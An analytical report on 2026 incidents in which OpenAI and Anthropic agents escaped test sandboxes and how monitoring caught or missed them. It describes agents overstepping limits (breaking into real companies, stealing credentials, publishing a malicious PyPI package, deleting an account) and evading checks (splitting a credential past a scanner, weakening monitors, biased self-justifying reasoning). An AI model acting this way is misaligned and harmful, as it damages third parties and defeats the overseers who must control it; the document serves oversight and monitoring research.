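After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning and outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the attack. In at least one of those runs, agents had also increasingly probed systems outside their task and shared data they weren't supposed to share. Evidence of the trend was therefore in the training logs before the July evaluation began. A routine offline monitor might have detected it, although OpenAI acknowledges that its own searches were helped by knowing what to look for.

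By 28 July, OpenAI had also found in its review that agents in the Hugging Face incident had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files, another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI had found a few more such accounts in connection with other evaluations. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly, and said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

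Another case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access dated from 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 44 days later. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August doesn't mention the case, so readers can't tell from it whether the company found the access in its own logs or heard about it from someone else.

In several other cases, outsiders clearly reported the agents' activity before OpenAI did. In early September the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit group of AI researchers, documented that agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board in May and June, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had left messages on ten more websites, including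 a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of technology workers in Poland. The agents didn't hack these sites, and their messages were closer to spam. Still, the teacher's site had apparently preserved evidence that OpenAI had not yet reported.

On 11 May, RubyGems, a public store of software packages for the Ruby programming language, began receiving a flood of new accounts and junk packages, and it closed registration for four days. Security companies treated the episode as an attack by unknown criminals. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced it to OpenAI using the publicly available packages, without access to any of the agents' reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that one clue was the text "oai" in the name or author field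 of hundreds of the packages.

OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement on 11 September, 123 days after the flood began, and described their work as benign tasks that required public information. According to Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026), the agents were in a training run, filling in spreadsheets and compiling reports without full internet access. Kitts and colleagues also concluded that the agents had tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI told journalists that it couldn't verify this. Its own agents' transcripts ought to be the best place to check, so either the relevant ones were incomplete or missing, or the review hadn't reached them yet.

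The investigators understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) sees two possible explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the episode in its logs after two similar cases had come to light, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The first would be a failure to read or recognise what was in the logs, and the second a failure to act on it.

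OpenAI may also simply not have reached the RubyGems case yet, since it told ITPro that it was ranking cases by the type and severity of their effect on others. If so, when it handles a case depends heavily on how it judges severity. Infobae argues that the company has an interest in classifying accidents by what the agents intended, which would make this one a case of harmless research. But its effects included closing a public service to new users for four days and leaving security staff looking for a criminal who didn't exist.

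### What one case can establish

OpenAI's case report shows that staff had noticed the message board long before the attack, but their knowledge either didn't reach the people in charge or didn't persuade anyone to stop the runs. More logging would not have fixed that. Between 8 and 13 July, the problem was instead that no monitor was reading the existing records. These failures need different remedies, and OpenAI has since announced both wider monitoring and new rules for paging staff and pausing runs.

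The same report can't show how often such failures happen. OpenAI reconstructed these signals because an attack followed them. It would have had no obvious reason to mention any similar alerts that its staff dismissed without consequence, or any other group of agents they caught in time. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of alerts its responders handled or the share that were false. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the decision of 27 June was an unusual lapse or the staff's normal response to a port sweep.

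## Anthropic's stored transcripts: problems found by going back

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's first public statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases, in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Staff soon found transcripts suggesting that this had happened, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. A day later it had identified three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in storage for about three months.

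Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this review covered 141,006 runs, six of which contained a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

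Waiting for complaints would not have revealed the problem. When Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July, it could reach only two, and neither had detected the activity.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its stored transcripts, so the review was a retrospective scan rather than unprompted detection. Anthropic calls it proactive, which is fair in that none of the victims had asked for it. The same search would presumably have found the April incident if Anthropic had run it in May.

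### Four incidents in seven runs

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. None of the prompts listed the systems a model was allowed to attack.

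| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took administrator control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one | Attacked the real company's website, copied user data and deleted a user account | The site stopped responding |
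| Claude Mythos 5 | Documents in the exercise named a Python package that didn't exist | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public store of Python software, then used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

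PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems ran it first. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that routinely install new packages to check them. PyPI's automatic checks limited the damage, but they didn't lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

The transcripts contained early warnings. In the January run, the model tried to give up eight times, and a simple program that counted failed attempts to quit could have alerted someone. The Mythos 5 run reached the internet at action 30 but published its package only around action 1,400 of 1,881. In between, the model tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. The seven runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Even if this run was the shortest, a live monitor would have had about seven hours to raise an alert before the model published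 the package, assuming its actions were evenly spaced.

### From 141,006 transcripts to 481 million

The first scan missed the January incident because it never opened the transcript, so a more accurate reader would not have helped. In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The search left out a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August, about seven months after the January incident, and only because Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of transcripts for METR, the outside organisation that had helped to investigate OpenAI's agents.

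Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The proportions were:

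9.2 million ÷ 481 million ≈ 1.9% flagged by the first stage

7 ÷ 9.2 million ≈ 1 incident run in 1.3 million flagged transcripts

7 ÷ 481 million ≈ 1 incident run in 69 million transcripts

A company with this many records has to let a model do nearly all of the reading. If a person spent one minute on each flagged transcript, the work would take about 153,000 hours, or 85 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. Without the first stage, it would take about 4,450 person-years. A minute is much too short, because the incident transcripts that Anthropic analysed in depth each contained more than a thousand actions.

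The first stage was useful because it only searched for web addresses and didn't try to judge anyone's conduct. The search took far less computing than having Claude read the transcripts, and it removed 98% of them before that reading began. Nearly everything it flagged must have been innocent, since web addresses are common in ordinary programming work. If Claude had wrongly passed on one flagged transcript in a thousand, people would have had 9,200 to check. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts Claude passed on or how many of those people read. Another company would need these figures most to plan a similar scan.

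The second scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which gave some assurance that there were no more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the scan as evidence of how much it takes for a company to know what its models have done, and points out that a January incident still took until August to find. Anthropic found that incident in the set that its first search missed, before it started on the 481 million, so the size of the archive didn't cause the delay.

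It is hard to judge how much assurance this review gives. Finding four known incidents again is a useful check, similar to planting runs with known faults, but all four involved an open internet connection. The filter would have discarded any run whose transcript contained no internet address, even if the agent had done serious damage. Claude may also have accepted another Claude model's excuses, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when the company re-ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript. The four incidents do not include one that UK AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess that incident separately.

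At 200 runs a day, the furniture shop would accumulate 73,000 transcripts a year, about half as many as Anthropic's first scan covered. But it would need a different filter, such as one for merged records with different birth dates, because a search for internet addresses would not find the Keller deletion.

### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had told the models that they were offline, and two of the three models then known to be involved had mostly written that they were in a simulation. On this account, the models had acted on false information. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

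By September the company had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now saw two kinds of misaligned behaviour in the transcripts: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm.

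The Mythos 5 run provides the best evidence for the change. Researchers took the tool outputs from the transcript and showed them one at a time, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. It could apparently interpret the evidence correctly, but didn't once it had committed to a plan.

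The researchers also edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from chosen points, including one just before it committed to the PyPI plan. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of restarts in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without them. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

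The same test gave a less reassuring result for the internal research model. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic concedes that the original stop may have been luck, but adds that a small chance of stopping can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely.

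Opus 4.7 fits the July explanation somewhat better. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In restarts from the unedited transcript, it interacted with the real site about 69% of the time. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A sentence in the original prompt about which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented this incident, though that would be no excuse for deleting a stranger's account. (The July report mentioned stolen credentials and several hundred rows of data, but not the deletion.)

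Anthropic ran these experiments itself, and AI graders classified most of the results. The company trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and that the models had no goals beyond the tasks they were given. The July explanation was more incomplete than wrong, because the misconfiguration gave the models access to real systems but their own behaviour caused the harm.

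Some of the new interpretation came from reading the transcripts more closely. In five places, for example, Mythos 5 had responded to signs of the real internet by writing that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. But the most persuasive evidence came from restarting the models with altered transcripts, which few companies that only use agents are equipped to do well. An operator who has only the log can see what an agent did and how it explained itself, but should be slow to accept the explanation. The operator can still stop an agent without settling its motives, and the hunt for cryptocurrency was reason enough to stop the Mythos 5 run.

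### The setting that disabled a filter and its log

Anthropic could scan for its escaped agents because their transcripts were intact. In another case, a single setting disabled both a guardrail and its log, so the usual record of a guardrail failure was missing. That case involved contractors' conversations with models rather than autonomous agents, but an operator could make the same mistake with an agent.

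Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 described a lapse in its safeguards against biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), classifiers meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build such a weapon did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly, and Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

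The cause was a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording suspicious traffic or sending it to reviewers. The review queue therefore contained nothing from these platforms, and only the raw transcripts showed what contractors had asked.

An empty queue should have looked odd, because some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job was to ask harmful questions. Anthropic could have noticed the fault by estimating how many of their messages should have been blocked. A test like the furniture shop's dummy deletion would have revealed it even sooner.

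The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic eventually found the gap. Anthropic did receive an outside tip in April 2026, but it was about contractors who had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain an API key, a credential that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic closed off that access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Staff may have come across the disabled classifiers while dealing with the tip, in which case an outsider indirectly prompted the discovery. Or someone may have found the flag during a routine check of the settings, which would count as unprompted detection but wouldn't have come from reading logs.

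The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report. That report did not treat the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating from very low to low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as a quiet retroactive change to the category of non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

To find out what had happened in those eleven months, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had either legitimate or harmful uses. If each transcript takes ten minutes, reading all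 92 takes about 15 hours. The scan covered 133 million exchanges but needed very little human time, because the question was narrow and the results could be sorted by who had written them.

The sorting is also the weak point. According to a footnote in the Risk Report, a red-teaming role was the kind of job a malicious applicant could have used, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If five of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

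### Was anyone watching?

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "It seems like they weren't even looking," NDTV Profit reports. An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to a statement that the company was reviewing its models' wider activity, but that review came after the fact and so didn't rebut his criticism.

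His remark is too strong for OpenAI, whose staff saw several warnings and failed to act on them. It fits Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations better, since Anthropic has not described anyone noticing the break-ins before 23 July, and its concession about real-time monitoring supports him. But the company did have routine offline monitoring of its staff's use of agents. Like OpenAI, it watched the agents that did its everyday work more closely than those it was testing for their ability to attack computers.

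The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recounts a case in which an employee not covered by Anthropic's everyday monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task. The task involved starting more agents, also unmonitored, on a group of machines with access to very sensitive resources. People noticed only because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic acknowledges that its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such machines.

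thezvi uses the break-ins to challenge one of the Risk Report's arguments for low risk, which is that automated monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. Anthropic had failed to notice models hacking real organisations until OpenAI's case prompted it to look, so why assume that it would notice next time? The objection is a good one, although thezvi overstates the scale by treating all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access. Anthropic's figure is for the runs in which it thought a model could have obtained access.

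Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and found its reply of 24 August insufficient. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered which models, evaluation types and dates the 141,006 runs included, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

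He was right to doubt the number of incidents. Anthropic found the fourth in August, though not necessarily before it replied to him, and disclosed it a week after his second letter. The September assessment answers some of his other complaints. It lists the main kinds of transcript in the larger scan, but not their dates, and gives the results of the follow-up experiments he had asked about. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now examine the most serious case. It has withheld the others, saying in July that this was necessary to protect the organisations affected.

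Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, whether they had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Such logs could have exposed the misconfiguration without anyone interpreting a model's reasoning, because an exercise meant to be offline should make no outside connections. Anthropic said in July that both companies could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly, which implies that at least some logs existed. Neither the July report nor the September assessment identifies who was responsible for reading them.

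## What continuous monitoring of working agents has found

At OpenAI, a monitor reviewed nearly all the transcripts from the coding agents staff used for everyday work. It found problems in these logs that no employee had reported, without being prompted by a network alert. During the same months, nobody was reading the transcripts of the agents OpenAI was testing.

### OpenAI's coding agents

Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that when an employee's session with a coding agent ends, the full record goes to GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. The record includes the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the agent's replies and chain of thought, and every tool call with its output. The reviewing model looks for conduct that doesn't match what the user wanted or that breaks the company's security and compliance rules. Within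 30 minutes of the session's end, it gives anything suspicious a category and a severity level and alerts staff. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team review the moderate alerts. People see only the conversations that the model flags, which OpenAI presents as a way to limit how much of its employees' work other people read.

By March 2026 the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. It had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and, in real use, none at the highest level. Taking five months as 150 days, that makes:

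1,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 7 moderate alerts a day

Checking seven alerts at ten minutes each takes little more than an hour. If the total was 30 million sessions, OpenAI had about 200,000 a day, and the hypothetical monitor in the earlier base-rate calculation would have raised about 200 false alarms a day. OpenAI's monitor is either much more precise than that or requires much stronger evidence before it raises a moderate alert. Either explanation could be right, because Tarre doesn't give the number of low-severity alerts or the share of the 1,000 that were real. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's red-teamers, who were deliberately provoking the agents.

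In one of the real cases, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. It disguised suspicious content and built a piece of code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI found this through monitoring, without anyone complaining. It concluded that the wording of its developer prompt had encouraged the behavior and changed the prompt. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

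OpenAI also compared the alerts with the problems employees had reported through internal channels. The monitor had flagged all of those problems, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. Tarre doesn't give the number of reports, which affects how reassuring this result is. If there were ten, a monitor that catches only 74% of such problems would still flag all ten about one time in twenty. If there were 100, a monitor that catches 97% would flag them all about as often. Employees can only report problems they notice, so the comparison doesn't test the monitor on problems they overlook.

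The highest severity level is for rare and more serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A count of zero is informative, because 30 million sessions is a lot. If such sessions were common enough to set off three top-level alerts on average in that time, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. That gives a rough upper limit:

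highest likely number of such sessions ≈ 3 ÷ the share that the monitor would recognise

If the monitor caught every case of scheming, finding none would put the upper limit at three sessions in 30 million. If it caught one in ten, the limit would be 30, and if it caught one in a hundred, 300. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary use, and a model that schemes well is presumably harder to catch. Finding no cases is therefore good evidence against frequent, clumsy scheming but much weaker evidence against skilful scheming.

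The monitor also couldn't flag sessions that it never received. OpenAI put these at less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from bespoke or local setups. But in October 2026 METR examined OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong. It estimated that the system was set up to monitor only about 75% to 94% of their traffic, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The two figures needn't conflict, because OpenAI's was seven months older and described its standard coding agents. Still, METR's estimate covers the stronger models, which most need monitoring.

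### Sessions that last for days

Some newer models work on a single task for hours, days or even weeks. Reviewing a session only after it ends is adequate when it lasts twenty minutes, but after a session this long it may be far too late to repair any damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began using one such model, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about two months earlier.

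Previous models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which required submitting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

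In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and had its program reassemble them while running. The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The agent that met the "Access is denied" error had done something very similar. A guardrail that checks one action at a time may allow every step of such a plan.

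OpenAI paused access to the model. The company says limited, monitored use revealed the problems, but doesn't say whether the monitor, a user or someone on GitHub noticed them first. Neither case was hard to notice, since the model had published its work on a public website in one and explained its actions to the user in the other. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi raises the possibility that models may also escape for reasons that don't lead them to announce it, so nobody finds out.

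Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a live monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. If the model seems to be getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The alert quickly reaches someone who knows what the task was, but that person also wants it finished and may be too willing to continue.

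OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, but OpenAI gives no figures, and the model may not have repeated its earlier actions in the replays.

OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. That seems generous for at least two of its examples, which look minor given the harm they did but rather worse given what the model attempted. In one, the model logged into its user's other machines and tried to log into some of other employees' machines, without a good reason. This resembles the port sweep that OpenAI's staff let pass in June. In the other, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out.

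On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited access several weeks earlier. That statement doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR collected cases from several companies for its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of the agents that AI companies were using internally in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort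 to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The companies' monitors varied in quality. They had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that it was possible to disable or fool them.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had 44 entries in June 2026, each describing an agent that acted clearly against its user's intention. They came from four kinds of source:

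| Source | Incidents | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 | The most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, after a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
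| Companies taking part in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use, and it left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24, which probably reflects how much it publishes more than how badly its models behave.

METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest is for an agent that stayed within its task, and the highest is for one that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard a human would have found it to do the same, and deception by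 how hard it would have been to discover reliably. (Seven of the incidents came from the system card for Opus 4.7 itself.)

None of the agents in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. METR infers that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied". That inference is weaker than it sounds because the list includes only cases somebody had already caught, so an agent that had successfully erased its traces wouldn't be on it. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

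A reader may also fail to recognise evidence that is intact. In 25 of the incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The transcript of Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident was also intact, but it still misled a monitor.

The events of the summer fit METR's claim better, but they also show the importance of its condition, "if applied". OpenAI and Anthropic had transcripts of agents breaking into real systems, but no monitor was reading them. The abandoned German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Each post presumably required a tool call, so even a simple count of connections to the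 wiki might have revealed the problem.

By October, the premise that agents leave monitors alone no longer held. OpenAI reported that month that agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during routine coding work, though it didn't class these cases as its most severe, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. If OpenAI was still using its March severity scale, having no cases at the top level wouldn't rule out interference with the monitor. METR had also changed its emphasis. In the 6 October entry of its *Updates*, it warned that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and that companies should treat the tools for observing them as critical to security. METR's claim was reasonable for the cases it had in June, but operators can no longer assume that the monitor will stay on.

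### What the counts leave out

Monitoring counts only the problems the monitor recognises, which distorts the mix of problems reported as well as the total. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's runs go wrong in a month. In 100 of them the agent gets around a restriction, and in the other 900 it makes a quiet mistake like the Keller deletion. The monitor recognises 90% of the evasions, because they leave error messages and odd commands in the transcript, but only 1% of the quiet mistakes. It reports 90 evasions and 9 mistakes, so evasions make up about nine-tenths of the reported problems but only one-tenth of the actual ones. If the company then halves its evasions, its alerts fall by about 45% but its bad runs by only 5%.

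These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's results may have a similar bias. Its monitor mostly found agents trying too hard to get past restrictions. That may well be the most common serious failure among coding agents, but it is also among the easiest to see in a transcript, particularly when the model writes down what it is doing.

OpenAI has described a way to look for failures that nobody has defined in advance. A reasoning model reads conversations for signs that the user is dissatisfied, including subtle ones the user may not be aware of giving, and tries to work out what went wrong. This depends on the user reacting, and an agent working alone overnight gets no reactions. Even a user who reads the agent's report may not show dissatisfaction if they don't know that something went wrong. The clerk at the furniture shop, for example, would have been pleased to read that the agent had merged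 1,200 duplicates.

A company can also have people read a random sample of the runs that its monitor passed. If a fault affects one run in 1,000, they would need to read about 3,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes each, this takes 500 hours. A large company could do that much reading for a common fault, but a fault that affects one run in a million would need a thousand times as much.

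The number of incidents can vary enormously depending on how an incident is defined. On 26 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This is far more than OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts, but Mills' unnamed sources used a much broader definition. It included failed attempts and internal tests, including some tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm.

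Mills also explains that the number could get so large because the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad runs adds up to a large total. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test it couldn't solve any other way. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, though the rate doesn't apply to ordinary customer tasks.

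It isn't clear how many of these incidents a monitor flagged at the time. At least some of the review is retrospective, since Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the difficulty of understanding "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Mother Jones reports that OpenAI had disclosed six cases on 16 September in which models did things such as covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet. Invented data is especially hard to count, because a run that contains it can look like a success. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A shared definition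 of an incident would also let people compare companies' counts.

All of these figures come from AI developers or their evaluators. None of METR's 44 cases came from an ordinary business reporting on its own agents. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that current incident monitoring doesn't effectively find scheming in real use, and introduces a prototype method that searches public sources for it. Those sources probably contain mostly failures that someone noticed and thought worth posting about, so a search would be much more likely to find an obvious failure like the PocketOS deletion than a quiet one like Mrs Keller's.

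Businesses that build agents on OpenAI's models can now have OpenAI's monitor check the agents' runs. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for these customers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, concentrating on consequential steps such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The system can also stop a conversation. OpenAI says that both monitoring and automatic stopping depend on how the customer's software sends its requests. A flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. The guide warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and it advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

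The Keller deletion was a destructive change, the sort this monitor looks for. But the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly, and the shop had asked for deletions, so it might not have flagged this one.

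## Tests of how well monitors and models read agent logs

A company can test a monitor on records of real incidents instead of planting faults in its logs. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this after the summer of 2026.

Tests like these measure how well a monitor recognises a fault that somebody has described to it or built it to find. Discovering a fault that nobody has specified is a separate ability, and operators need it whenever an agent goes wrong in a new way. A monitor told to look for stolen passwords might find every one and still miss the Keller deletion.

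### Monitors re-run on the summer's incidents

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is hard to assess because the company doesn't say which action would have triggered the page, or exactly when. The agents reached the internet about 76 hours before the break-in and started their new message board about 60 hours before it, so "more than a day" could mean an alert almost immediately after they reached the internet or one two days later. A two-day delay would have mattered, because about 44 hours before the break-in agents were already running code in the workspace of a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

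OpenAI also tried auto-review, the Codex feature that checks tool calls needing elevated permissions, on a set of runs from the attack. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged.

Anthropic published more detail. It ran several monitors on the transcripts of three of its four incidents:

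- Its cyber classifiers are filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking.
- Auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code, checks proposed actions before they run and blocks those that match a rule.
- Its offline monitor is Claude Opus 4.8 with instructions to look mainly for catastrophic sabotage, followed by a second filter.

The table shows the share of each model's actions or turns that they flagged or would have blocked.

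| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, reading only the model's actions | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, no percentage given |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Apparently none |

The classifiers are less useful than their results suggest. When they could also read the instructions, they flagged every transcript within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have stopped nearly all of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first scan, though only six contained a break-in. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers or auto mode in its cybersecurity evaluations because both flag too much.

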